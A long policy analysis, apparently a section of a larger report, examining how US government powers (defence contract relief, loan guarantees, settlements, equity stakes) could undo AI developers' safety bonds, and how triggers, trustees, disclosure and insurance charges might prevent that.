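Public Law 85-804, which Congress passed in 1958, is the closest existing law to a refund power. It lets the president authorise agencies to change contracts, regardless of most other contract law, when that would help national defence. Part 50 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation sets out the procedures, and its *Subpart 50.1* (2026) lists the armed services, the Treasury, NASA and the Commerce and Energy departments among the agencies with this power.

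An agency can use the power to pay a contractor more without getting anything in return. It can do this only if a loss on a defence contract would damage the contractor's ability to produce, and the agency finds the contractor's work essential to national defence. The cause of the loss doesn't matter, but the agency may pay only enough to prevent the damage.

Forfeiting a safety bond would not normally count as a loss on a defence contract, so a developer would have to point to another loss. Suppose it forfeits $50 million in cash and is also losing $40 million on a logistics contract with the army. It could have absorbed the $40 million before the forfeiture, but now it can truthfully say that the loss threatens its work. The army can then raise the contract price by $40 million without either side mentioning the bond.

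Officials may not use the law to waive a performance bond or any other bond "required by law". A safety bond required by Congress should therefore have protection that a bond negotiated by one department might lack. But this limit applies only to waivers, so it would not stop the $40 million price rise.

For amounts above $150 million, the agency must notify the Armed Services committees of both houses and wait until Congress has been in session for 60 days. The $40 million increase needs only a senior official's approval. The agency must keep the developer's request, the evidence and a signed memorandum of its decision. It can also ask the developer what minimum sum it needs, how it has tried to borrow elsewhere, and what pay, bonuses and dividends it has handed out. These are good questions for any rescue, but the answers go into the agency's files, where outsiders may never see them.

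The same rules forbid officials from using the power in a way that encourages "carelessness and laxity" among people working on defence, which comes close to a ban on creating charity hazard. The *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, drops that sentence from Part 50 but keeps the limit on waiving bonds and the $150 million notice.

The head of an agency can also promise in advance to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks. The agency does not have to notify the committees of such an indemnity, which can exceed the money Congress has appropriated. It normally covers claims by people the contractor has injured, so it would not repay a bond forfeited for skipping a test. But it could remove much of the developer's other reason to be careful, the risk of having to pay those claims, so a bond's designer should check for an indemnity before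 setting the bond's size.

### Loans under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president guarantee private loans, or lend directly, to secure goods and technology needed for national defence. Normally the president must first determine that the company cannot borrow on reasonable terms elsewhere. This condition should exclude a developer with plenty of cash.

In June 1970 the Nixon administration planned to use the act to guarantee $200 million of loans to Penn Central, a failing railway. Members of Congress objected, the administration dropped the plan, and the railway filed for bankruptcy that month. Congress then restricted guarantees intended mainly to save a company from insolvency. Before making one, the president must certify that the company's failure would seriously harm defence production, and send Congress a detailed justification at least ten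 days in advance.

Ten days' notice gives opponents little time, but it makes a secret rescue difficult. Some of the act's other conditions do not apply during a national emergency, and the United States usually has dozens of declared emergencies in force. Congress renews most of the act for only a few years at a time, so anyone assessing a bond should check which powers are current.

A loan offsets a forfeiture by much less than the loan's face value. If a guarantee cuts the interest on a $1 billion loan by three percentage points, the developer saves $30 million a year, which is far too little to make up for a $4 billion forfeiture.

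### Settling a claim for less

When a company owes the government money, an agency can generally settle claims of up to $100,000 on its own. Larger claims go to the Justice Department, which decided what to collect from HSBC and Boeing.

Federal standards allow officials to accept less than the full debt if the debtor cannot pay, if collecting would cost too much, or if they doubt they could prove the claim in court. For a penalty, they can also consider whether the smaller sum would still deter future breaches. Deterrence is the right test for a safety bond, but the officials who apply it are the ones under pressure to settle. No general rule requires them to publish their reasons, and a settlement is normally final unless someone obtained it by fraud.

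The president can also forgive federal criminal fines and forfeitures by pardon. In March 2025, Trump pardoned the company behind the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, two months after a court fined it $100 million. A pardon covers offences against the United States, so it would not cancel a debt under a private contract. The Supreme Court said in 1877 that a pardon cannot take back money that has gone to someone else with a legal right to it. A prompt payment to an accident fund should therefore be safe from a later pardon.

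### Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve

In 2008 the Federal Reserve could make an emergency loan to a single company, as it did to AIG. The Dodd-Frank Act ended that by requiring emergency programmes to be open to a broad group, which the Fed defines as at least five eligible borrowers. A programme cannot be set up to help a particular company avoid bankruptcy, and insolvent companies may not borrow. The Treasury secretary must approve each programme.

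Within seven days the Fed has to give congressional committees its justification, the borrowers' names and the terms, though it can ask that only the committees' leaders see the names. It then has to report every 30 days.

The Fed cannot waive a safety bond, and these rules make it an unlikely source of a refund for a single developer. A programme to support data-centre debt could still meet them. The Fed bought corporate bonds under the same rules in 2020, so it can help an industry when markets stop functioning. A developer that had forfeited its safety bond might benefit, but so would developers that had kept their promises.

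### Lockheed and the special act of 1971

Congress can override any of these limits by law. It did something similar for Lockheed, then the country's largest defence contractor, which received two kinds of help in 1971.

The first was administrative. Lockheed was losing heavily on the C-5A, a giant military transport plane, under a contract that limited what the air force would pay. The Pentagon used Public Law 85-804 to rewrite the contract. Lockheed accepted a fixed loss of $200 million, and the government took on the remaining costs. Two years later Congress added the requirement for advance notice, which originally applied to amounts above $25 million.

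Lockheed's other problem was a civilian airliner, the TriStar. Rolls-Royce, the British company making its engines, collapsed in February 1971. The British government would continue work on the engine only if it had some assurance that Lockheed would survive, and Lockheed's banks would not lend another $250 million without a federal guarantee. After the Penn Central affair, the administration asked Congress for a special law.

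The House approved the Lockheed loan guarantee by 192 votes to 189, and the Senate by 49 to 48. A board of the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised the guarantee. Lockheed could not pay dividends while it lasted, and the government had first claim on important assets if the company defaulted. Lockheed repaid the loans, the guarantee ended in 1977, and the government earned about $30 million in fees.

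Taxpayers profited from the guarantee, but the rescue was not harsh on the people responsible. Lockheed's shareholders still owned the company, and its chairman, Daniel Haughton, kept his job until a bribery scandal in 1976. The government wanted to preserve a company that made its weapons, and the jobs there. The country did not need the TriStar itself, since McDonnell Douglas was building a similar plane, the DC-10.

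The 1971 Lockheed case is evidence about refunds rather than waivers, because nobody was deciding whether to collect a safety penalty. A developer planning to break a promise could hardly count on winning in the Senate by one vote, as Lockheed did, but it might count on the Pentagon to rewrite a contract, which required no vote.

### Proposals for the government to own shares

Officials who want to help a developer usually have to use one of these powers deliberately. A government that owned part of the developer would also have a financial reason to avoid harming it.

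The US government has taken shares in more than 20 companies since 2025, according to *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026). *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that on June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might do the same with AI companies and called such a partnership "a beautiful thing". OpenAI had first approached the White House about the idea more than a year earlier, according to *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026).

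On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5 percent of the company. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, the stake would have been worth $42.6 billion. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund, and other large developers would give up similar stakes. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). At the time, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models.

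Later that day, many outlets reported that Anthropic and the administration had denied discussing a government stake in the company. These reports relied on one unnamed person who spoke to Reuters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake*. Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond. In his September interview with TIME, Trump ruled out nationalising the laboratories but said of taking shares, "I might. Maybe I could do that," according to Stan.

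Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 18 would take half the shares of the largest AI companies for the public through a one-time tax. A commission of seven would vote the shares and could block decisions that hurt the public, according to his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* reports that the tax would cover companies with more than $200 million of revenue from AI, and that companies with other businesses would have to separate those businesses within 90 days. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (June 2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

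### What collecting costs a government that owns shares

Suppose the state owns 5 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion, a stake worth $50 billion. If collecting a $4 billion bond cuts the company's value by a tenth, the state's stake loses $5 billion. The state ends up $1 billion worse off even if the whole bond goes to the Treasury, and $5 billion worse off if the money goes to an accident fund.

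Huddleston and DeHaven, who work for the libertarian Cato Institute and generally oppose government ownership, warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that reduce the value of a company the government partly owns. Senator Angus King, an independent, calls this kind of problem a "built-in conflict of interest" (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*).

Most of the $100 billion fall in the developer's value would come from the news that it had broken its promise, rather than from the $4 billion payment. If arbitrators have already announced the breach, the shares will already have fallen, and a waiver would recover only a little of the loss. Collecting the bond would then take $4 billion out of the company and cost the state about $0.2 billion as a shareholder.

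The stake therefore gives officials a stronger reason to prevent a finding of breach than to waive the bond afterwards. They could delay an inspection, withhold evidence or press for a narrow definition of breach. In the formula for deterrence, that would lower d, the chance of proof, even if q, the chance of collection, stayed high. Keeping the payment away from officials would not solve this unless someone else also controlled the investigation.

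A larger stake makes the conflict worse. Under Sanders's plan, the public fund would own half the shares, so it would lose $50 billion from the same fall in value, and with it some of the dividends promised to the public. His office argues that the companies would bear such a loss and not the government, but the fund would lose the money even though taxpayers had not paid for the shares.

Such losses are more likely to influence a president, who can take credit when the government's shares rise, as Trump has done with Intel, than a prosecutor, who gains nothing from the rise. Depending on how the fund is designed, voters could also feel the losses. Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent favoured putting AI shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred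 a type of sovereign wealth fund. Collecting a forfeiture would be harder if millions of families could see it reduce their children's savings.

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Semafor, expects AI companies to pay no ordinary dividends for a very long time. If he is right, the government's gains would come almost entirely from a rising share price, so bad news about a developer would cost the government more.

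Government shareholdings also make refunds easier to justify. Senator Tim Kaine told Chalfant that companies competing for Defense Department contracts already fear it will favour firms it partly owns. An official who gives a developer a generous contract after a forfeiture could argue that taxpayers will recover some of the money through their shares, though with a 5 percent stake they would recover at most 5 cents of each extra dollar.

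### The case for a public stake

If AI makes a few companies enormously rich, owning shares in them would give the public part of the gain without requiring the government to predict next year's profits or write a new tax. Such gains can be large. By July 2026, Intel's shares had risen nearly 400 percent since the government bought its stake, though Axios notes that chip stocks had risen generally.

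Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, makes a careful case for a small public stake in AI developers. People who share in the profits may be more willing to accept AI, and governments that supply computing power or contracts could reasonably ask for something in return. Governments could also negotiate rights to keep essential public services running if the developer failed, which would remove one reason for waiving a bond.

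Kalash warns that companies would buy "political indulgence" and proposes protections against it. An independent fund, separate from any ministry that regulates or buys AI, would hold the shares. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and the state would promise not to exempt companies from liability or rescue them automatically. Separating the fund would help, particularly if its managers could not contact the safety regulator about individual cases. The promise not to rescue companies is weaker, because a future government would have the same reasons to break it as any other government.

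If the state mainly wants control, it can get some without a large financial stake. Deutscher mentions the "golden share" that the government received in US Steel, which lets it veto plant closures and certain other decisions. A similar share in an AI developer might let the state stop the company from closing a military service after a forfeiture. The state would not lose $5 billion when the company's ordinary shares fell, but it could still use its veto to bargain over the bond.

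### Automatic triggers

The simplest way to prevent a waiver is to give nobody discretion over the forfeiture. The developer could arrange a standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay on receiving specified documents. For a bond against early release, the documents might be a record that customers could use the model on June 1 and a laboratory's statement that it had not signed its report by then. The bank checks only the documents, and a court will normally stop the payment only for serious fraud.

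That takes the decision away from a minister who would like more time. But it works only for breaches that a simple record can prove, so it can't cover a promise to take adequate care with a model's weights. Political pressure may also shift from the payment to the laboratory that has to produce the documents.

In 1991, Congress tried to stop U.S. regulators from leaving failing banks open, as they had with many savings institutions in the 1980s. It required them to take over a bank, usually within 90 days, once its capital fell to 2 percent of its assets. The rule did force action, but reported capital often didn't fall until after loans had gone bad. Many banks that failed after 2008 still cost the insurance fund a lot of money.

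Congress can also cancel an automatic rule when the result becomes unpopular. In December 2017 it passed large tax cuts that would have set off automatic spending cuts under a 2010 budget law, then exempted the tax cuts from that law the same week. But an automatic rule still forces supporters of a waiver to hold a public vote, which is much harder than persuading one official to wait.

The main drawback is that an honest developer can lose its money without breaking its promise. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that something else sets off the trigger, such as thieves using a stolen password to release an untested model to the public. On a $4 billion bond, the developer would lose an average of $80 million a year. A surety would charge for that risk, and a smaller developer might not be able to afford the bond.

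### An independent trustee

A trustee who holds the money can correct such mistakes. If the trustee waits 60 days after the trigger, hears the developer's case and catches three out of four mistakes, the honest developer's average loss falls to $20 million a year.

The hearing also lets officials put pressure on the trustee. Suppose that pressure leads the trustee to excuse a third of the developers whose breach has been proved. In the earlier example, with an even chance of proof and a $1 billion gain, the expected loss falls from $2 billion to about $1.3 billion. The bond still deters, so the design has some room for error. If the developer also expects a refund of a quarter of the money, its expected loss falls to $1 billion, the same as the gain, and the bond is barely large enough.

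A private trustee is probably safer than a new federal agency. Trump has dismissed members of several commissions that Congress intended to be independent, but he cannot dismiss a bank's trust department. The bank may still be tempted to please the government or the developer to win their business. Paying it a fixed fee in advance and barring it from other work for either of them would reduce that temptation. The trustee should also owe its legal duty to whoever receives the money, so that they could sue if it gave in to pressure.

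None of this gives the trustee any control over contracts, loans or tax relief, so a developer could lose the full $4 billion and start negotiating a refund with the Pentagon the next day.

### Beneficiaries who can sue

An accident fund with a legal right to the money can go to court if the trustee refuses to pay. That right could also make a waiver expensive for Congress. The Fifth Amendment requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, a rule Huddleston and DeHaven cite as an obstacle to Sanders's stock tax. If a proven breach gave the fund a property right in the bond, a law cancelling the payment would spare the developer but might require taxpayers to compensate the fund, making the cost of the waiver visible.

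Private rights are less secure when national security is involved. In January 1981 President Carter helped end the Iran hostage crisis by agreeing to terminate American companies' lawsuits against Iran and cancel their court holds on Iranian assets. The companies could take their claims to a tribunal in The Hague, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. A president might similarly try to remove a bond dispute from the courts, especially if the developer's model was in use during a war.

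Foreign beneficiaries would be harder to override if the money and the contract were also abroad. In 2005 Argentina passed a law forbidding its government to pay investors who had rejected its debt restructuring. Those investors sued in New York, whose law governed many of the bonds. In 2016 Argentina repealed the law and paid the four main groups of investors about $4.65 billion. If a London bank held a developer's deposit under English law, an English court might order payment even after Congress had forgiven the debt.

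That protection would face political opposition. Few members of Congress would want to defend sending $4 billion from an American company to a foreign fund, and the government could threaten the bank with sanctions. A fund for both American and foreign victims might attract less opposition.

Beneficiaries can also demand money they aren't owed or settle for too little. If the forfeiture was triggered by mistake, the fund may still insist on payment, and the developer may spend years in court getting its money back. If the breach is real, the developer may offer the fund $2 billion now to avoid the same delay, and by accepting, the fund would privately waive the rest. The agreement should require a court to approve any settlement for less than the full sum, and should give more than one beneficiary the right to object.

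Even with excellent lawyers, the fund that received the forfeited money would struggle to stop the government from refunding the developer through a new contract. The fund would already have its $4 billion, so it would have no obvious loss to claim.

### Published reasons

A government unwilling to give up its power to waive the bond could agree to explain each use of it. Officials might have to publish a waiver 30 days before it took effect, with the amount, the name of whoever asked for it and the reasons. This would end secret waivers, and the state would lose some of its reputation for toughness with each public one.

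This is the easiest of the four methods for correcting a wrongly triggered forfeiture, because officials can say openly that the developer broke no promise and return the money. It is also the most open to bad waivers, because a government with a comfortable majority may not mind criticism and a defence ministry can classify the most important facts.

Officials may also give a reason that doesn't explain their decision. Under the rewritten Part 50, the memorandum approving relief for a contractor must include a sentence stating that the action "will facilitate the national defense", while the reasoning and calculations stay in the case file. For a safety bond, officials should publish which service would stop and how long a rival would need to replace it. An independent auditor with security clearance could check any figures that had to stay secret.

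The same duty could cover refunds. For two years after a forfeiture, any agency that gave the developer a loan, a price increase or a contract without competition could be required to publish the amount and the reason. Auditors could then compare the price with what other developers charged. They would miss some refunds, since nobody knows exactly what a unique model should cost, but they would at least question a contract worth $40 million more than a rival's.

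## Ruling out the rescue or charging for it

Publishing and auditing refunds would make rescues easier to see but wouldn't prevent them. A government could instead announce that it will never rescue an AI company, or accept that it probably would and charge the companies every year for the protection.

### Promises made before a crash

David Sacks made an early attempt to rule out a rescue in November 2025, when he said there would be no federal bailout. Weeks later he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of GDP growth, that a reversal would risk recession, and that "We can't afford to go backwards", according to the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Anyone who wanted a bailout could use the same argument, though Sacks wasn't asking for one.

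A year later most such promises came from Democrats. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, warned that investors may be gambling on a rescue like the one in 2008, and urged Congress to tell them now that none will come. He wants Congress to speak early because companies can still reduce their debts. Refusing a rescue once a panic has started can punish companies for borrowing too much, but it is too late to prevent the borrowing.

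Refusing a rescue may also win votes. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment*, argue that the Obama administration suffered because voters thought it had rescued the bankers who caused the crisis. They think Democrats could build a lasting majority by denying AI companies the same help. Hauser runs the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that in November asked Democrats to reject public funds for the industry under any circumstance. He said the answer should be "not one dollar more" if AI companies ask for help, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges Democrats to rule out any federal bailout of AI industry* (2026).

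A politician who expects to gain votes by refusing a rescue has a reason to keep the promise. But voters can change their minds quickly in a crash. On September 29, 2008, the House of Representatives voted down the $700 billion bank rescue by 228 votes to 205. Share prices plunged that day, and on October 3 the House passed an amended version by 263 to 171.

The Open Markets Institute tries to weaken any future case for a rescue by arguing that AI is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and that a technology company's collapse would not spread as a bank's does. The argument about spread is reasonable, at least for a developer whose lenders can absorb the loss. The argument about importance is hard to reconcile with how the government behaves, since the Pentagon needed about three months to move two-thirds of its AI work away from a single developer.

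Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC in September 2026 that the government would not give AI laboratories a "liability shield", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle 2026). He said that they had to take responsibility for themselves and could slow down whenever they wanted. This promise bears more directly on a safety bond than a promise about bankruptcy, because it concerns who pays when a developer does something wrong. But Bessent was only refusing to excuse the companies in advance. A waiver would normally happen when officials settled a particular claim for less, and he didn't rule that out.

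Some critics think these promises come too late. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the bailout has already started, citing government investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, and a $1 billion loan to restart a nuclear plant that will power Microsoft's. West (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that a bailout was "arguably already underway". This use of the word is too broad, since AI Now itself defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and Microsoft was in no danger of collapsing. Still, a government that already helps an industry in several ways will find it harder to convince anyone that it would stop in an emergency.

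### Whether the promises would bind anyone

The most formal of these promises is a resolution that Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced with 11 other House Democrats on October 29, 2026. The resolution would put the House on record against rescuing insolvent AI-related firms through the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund, capital injections or debt guarantees (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It also calls for executives who broke the law or took excessive risks to give back their gains. *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (Congressional Progressive Caucus, 2026) lists among its supporters a teachers' union and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

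The resolution would not change any law, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January, according to Manríquez's *‘Let Them Fail’* (2026). Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers and Waters is likely to chair the House committee that oversees banking. Schiff planned to introduce a similar resolution in the Senate, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026).

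Nobody appears to have introduced a bill to forbid a rescue of AI companies, but six U.S. senators sponsored one for cryptocurrency companies in March 2026. The *No Bailout for Crypto Act* would forbid federal agencies from giving those companies financial help to prevent their failure, and would shut them out of the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes and the Exchange Stabilization Fund.

A similar law for AI would be much stronger than a resolution because it would bind agencies. Congress could still repeal it in the week of a crash, but only by a public vote.

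The House resolution and the crypto bill both apply to failing companies. A law modeled on either would not stop officials from waiving a safety bond for a healthy developer, or from giving it a better contract afterwards. A broader definition of a bailout could cover both actions. The Open Markets Institute uses the legal scholar Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as loan guarantees, and covert ones, such as relief from taxes or other legal obligations. A waiver would be a covert bailout, so Congress could forbid it by name.

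### How an earlier ban worked in 2023

When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, officials obeyed the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on emergency loans to a single firm and still protected people who had no legal right to protection.

They used an exception in a 1991 banking law to cover the two banks' uninsured depositors, after two-thirds of the boards of the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had recommended it and the Treasury secretary had agreed in consultation with the president. The Fed also opened a new lending programme to every eligible bank, which satisfied the rule against helping just one. Banks could borrow the full face value of their government bonds, even though rising interest rates had pushed the market price well below it. For example, a bank could borrow $100 against a bond with a face value of $100 and a market price of $85.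 The Treasury backed the programme with $25 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund.

The ban had some effect, since the help went to depositors and to banks that were still open, not to the failed banks' shareholders. But Dodd-Frank did not ensure that large depositors would take losses.

An AI developer could not use the 1991 exception, because it is not a bank. But a broad Fed programme could still help its lenders, and the defence laws on contracts and loans would apply. To rule out rescue by law, legislators would therefore have to foresee and close each of these routes.

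### Trout's proposal to charge

Trout argues instead that because governments cannot refuse to pay for a disaster, they should require developers to buy insurance against one, priced by how dangerous each developer is. Trout's proposed AI Disaster Insurance Program would be compulsory for developers of models above a certain size. They would pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover harms too large for private insurers.

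Setting the fee is the hard part. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and experts, including the developers, would answer a regular survey about how likely each one was. To get honest answers, Trout suggests a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an opinion and predicts what the others will say, then earns a bonus if their own answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 40 percent of experts say a certain model has more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, but the group predicted that only 25 percent would say so, the experts who gave that answer earn a bonus.

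A developer has a reason to understate its own risk. Trout would either raise the bonuses until honest answers paid better or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. With the second option, developers would still have a reason to exaggerate their rivals' risks, so most of the experts would have to be independent. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

Some of the fees would go back to the industry to pay for safety research. The government would add to developers' own contributions under a formula that gives more to projects with many contributors. In its standard form, the formula sets a project's total funding by adding up the square roots of the contributions and squaring the sum. A project that received $4 million from one developer would get no public money, but one that received $1 million from each of four developers would get $12 million from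 the government, for a total of $16 million. Trout reasons that safety research benefits every developer, so each would otherwise wait for somebody else to pay for it.

The programme mainly concerns disasters, so it might not protect a developer that ran out of money because customers lost interest. Trout notes that no fee can repay the public for a catastrophe that the government doesn't survive. A fee could still make a developer more careful beforehand.

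### What nuclear operators, insurers and banks pay

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 shows how a government can charge for a guarantee without rewarding care. It originally gave each nuclear operator up to $500 million of public cover beyond its private insurance. The fee was $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat the reactor could produce, whether the operator was careful or careless, so the owner of a 3-million-kilowatt reactor paid $90,000 a year. Trout points out that such a fee could influence an operator only when the operator was choosing the size of the plant.

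The government stopped providing this cover for large reactors in 1982, and operators now insure one another. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes up to about $158 million per reactor, paid at no more than about $25 million a year. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps operators' liability at that amount and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate victims for anything beyond it. Nobody pays a fee for any compensation Congress might provide, although Fukushima cost about ten times as much as the American pool holds.

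A shared bill gives each operator a reason to care how the others run their plants. American operators began to police one another after Three Mile Island, but Congress had created the pool four years before the accident. Regulators also tightened their rules at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement in safety came from the pool. The industry's fear of public anger may have mattered more.

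The terrorism programme charges nothing in advance. Under terms that run to the end of 2027, it applies once an attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses across the industry. An insurer first pays losses equal to 20 percent of its yearly premiums from the types of insurance covered. The government then pays 80 percent of the rest, up to a limit of $100 billion for all losses in a year. For example, an insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of losses would pay $300 million and the government $400 million.

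Except after the largest attacks, the Treasury must levy a surcharge on commercial policies to recover 140 percent of what it paid. The owner of a well-guarded building would pay the same rate as the owner of an unguarded one, and an insurer that sold policies carelessly would pay no more than its competitors. This is consistent with the signs of moral hazard in the study that Trout cites, though the programme has had so few attacks to respond to that there is not much of a claims record to examine.

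The largest banks must fund themselves with more shareholders' money and less borrowing, but they keep the money. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's capital surcharges ranged from 1 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 4.5 percent for JPMorgan Chase. For a bank with $1 trillion of such assets, each percentage point requires $10 billion of extra capital.

The Fed based the surcharge on the chance that a bank fails multiplied by the damage its failure would do. A bank whose failure would do twice as much damage as another's should have enough extra capital to be half as likely to fail. The surcharge depends on size, complexity and connections with other banks, so a bank can reduce it by making its potential failure less damaging. A bank can also reduce the surcharge temporarily. In 2020, economists at the Fed found that the largest American banks cut back their derivatives in the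 last three months of the year, which lowered their surcharges.

Extra capital makes a bank safer, even if its managers become no more careful, because its owners can bear bigger losses before it needs a rescue. This is the clearest benefit in the three cases. A capital surcharge would also make an AI developer less likely to need public money, but it would not reward the developer for testing its models unless the regulator tied the size of the surcharge to testing.

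### A fair annual charge for one developer

A fair annual charge is the chance of a rescue that year multiplied by its cost. The developer from the earlier borrowing example owes $40 billion. If its lenders had expected no public support, they would have demanded 1.8 percentage points more than the Treasury pays. Assuming they would lose 60 percent of their money in a failure, that premium implies about a 3 percent chance of failure each year. The lenders acted as if the government had a 22 percent chance of rescuing the developer.

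Fully protecting those lenders would cost $24 billion, the amount they would otherwise lose. The fair charge is therefore 0.03 × 0.22 × $24 billion, or about $160 million a year. This matches the subsidy calculated earlier because the charge fully offsets the developer's savings on interest.

Each of those inputs could easily be wrong:

| Estimate | Chance of failure in a year | Chance of rescue after failure | Cost of rescue | Fair annual charge |
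|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 10% | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Middle | 3% | 22% | $24 billion | $160 million |
| High | 6% | 50% | $40 billion | $1.2 billion |

The high charge is 120 times the low one. That range is too wide, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. But raising only the chance of rescue from 10 to 50 percent increases the charge from about $70 million to $360 million.

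The middle estimate may also be too high, because lenders demand extra interest for the risk that losses will come in a recession. A government could reasonably charge for that risk too, since taxpayers can least afford a rescue then.

Estimates for nuclear power show how far experts can disagree even after decades of data. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the cap on operators' liability was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the figure at $600,000. Frontier AI has no comparable record of accidents, so the first charge would be partly a guess. But a charge of zero is also a guess, and it is certainly too low if the government might step in.

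### Does a price confirm the guarantee?

Opponents of charging object that a written guarantee makes a possible rescue a promised one. Lenders in the example thought the government had a 22 percent chance of rescuing them. If Congress guaranteed the debt by law, that chance would rise to nearly 100 percent, and the fair charge would rise to $720 million. If the industry's lobbyists kept the charge at $160 million, the developer would get a subsidy of $560 million a year, three and a half times the subsidy it got without a promise.

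The argument for a written guarantee is that an implicit one is worse, because the company pays nothing for it and it lacks the limits an insurer would usually set. A written contract can cap the amount, exclude shareholders and require inspections.

Evidence from banking supports both sides. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache found in 2002 that countries with explicit deposit insurance were more likely to have banking crises, especially where institutions were weak. But Reint Gropp and Jukka Vesala found in 2004 that European banks took less risk after their countries introduced explicit insurance. They argued that a clear promise to small depositors made it more believable that other lenders would lose money if a bank failed, so those lenders watched the banks more closely. A guarantee can apparently make companies more careful if people believe its limits will hold.

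Congress could also charge an AI developer without promising to rescue it. The capital surcharges give banks no right to a rescue, and the developer could pay a yearly levy on the same basis. After a few years the developer would probably claim that it had paid for help and deserved some, so the law should state that the levy buys no protection. Investors may not believe such a statement, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac showed, but the public would at least have collected some money before any rescue.

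### How each policy changes the bond

In the earlier example of a $4 billion bond, the developer expected to lose $0.6 billion by breaking its promise and stood to gain $1 billion. If the developer still expected a quarter of the bond to be refunded, a no-rescue promise would have to raise its estimate of the chance of collection from 40 to 67 percent to deter the breach. A resolution about insolvent companies seems very unlikely to do that.

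A law that prevented every refund would do more, raising the developer's expected loss to $0.8 billion if officials were as willing to collect the bond as before. But officials who know they can't help the developer after collecting may be more afraid of bankrupting it and more tempted to waive the bond. If the chance of collection fell to 30 percent, the expected loss would return to $0.6 billion. A ban on refunds therefore needs either a ban on waivers or a stake, such as shares, that the developer can lose without running out of cash.

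A flat yearly charge would not change the bond's deterrent effect, because the developer would pay it whether or not it committed a breach. A charge that rose after a proven breach would work like a second bond. Suppose the developer then owed an extra $200 million a year for five years. Each bill would be small enough that officials could hardly claim it endangered a military service, so the developer might think it had a 90 percent chance of having to pay. If the breach had a 50 percent chance of being proven, the increase would add $0.45 billion to the developer's expected loss, bringing the total to $1.05 billion, just enough to deter the breach.

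The government should never charge a developer for the chance that its bond will be waived. If a proven breach had a 5 percent chance of occurring in a year, and the government would then waive the $4 billion bond 60 percent of the time, the "fair" price of that leniency would be $120 million a year. A developer that paid it would have bought a lower expected penalty for breaking its promise. Any paid guarantee should therefore explicitly exclude safety forfeitures, so that the government could protect the developer's lenders in a crash and still refuse to return the bond.
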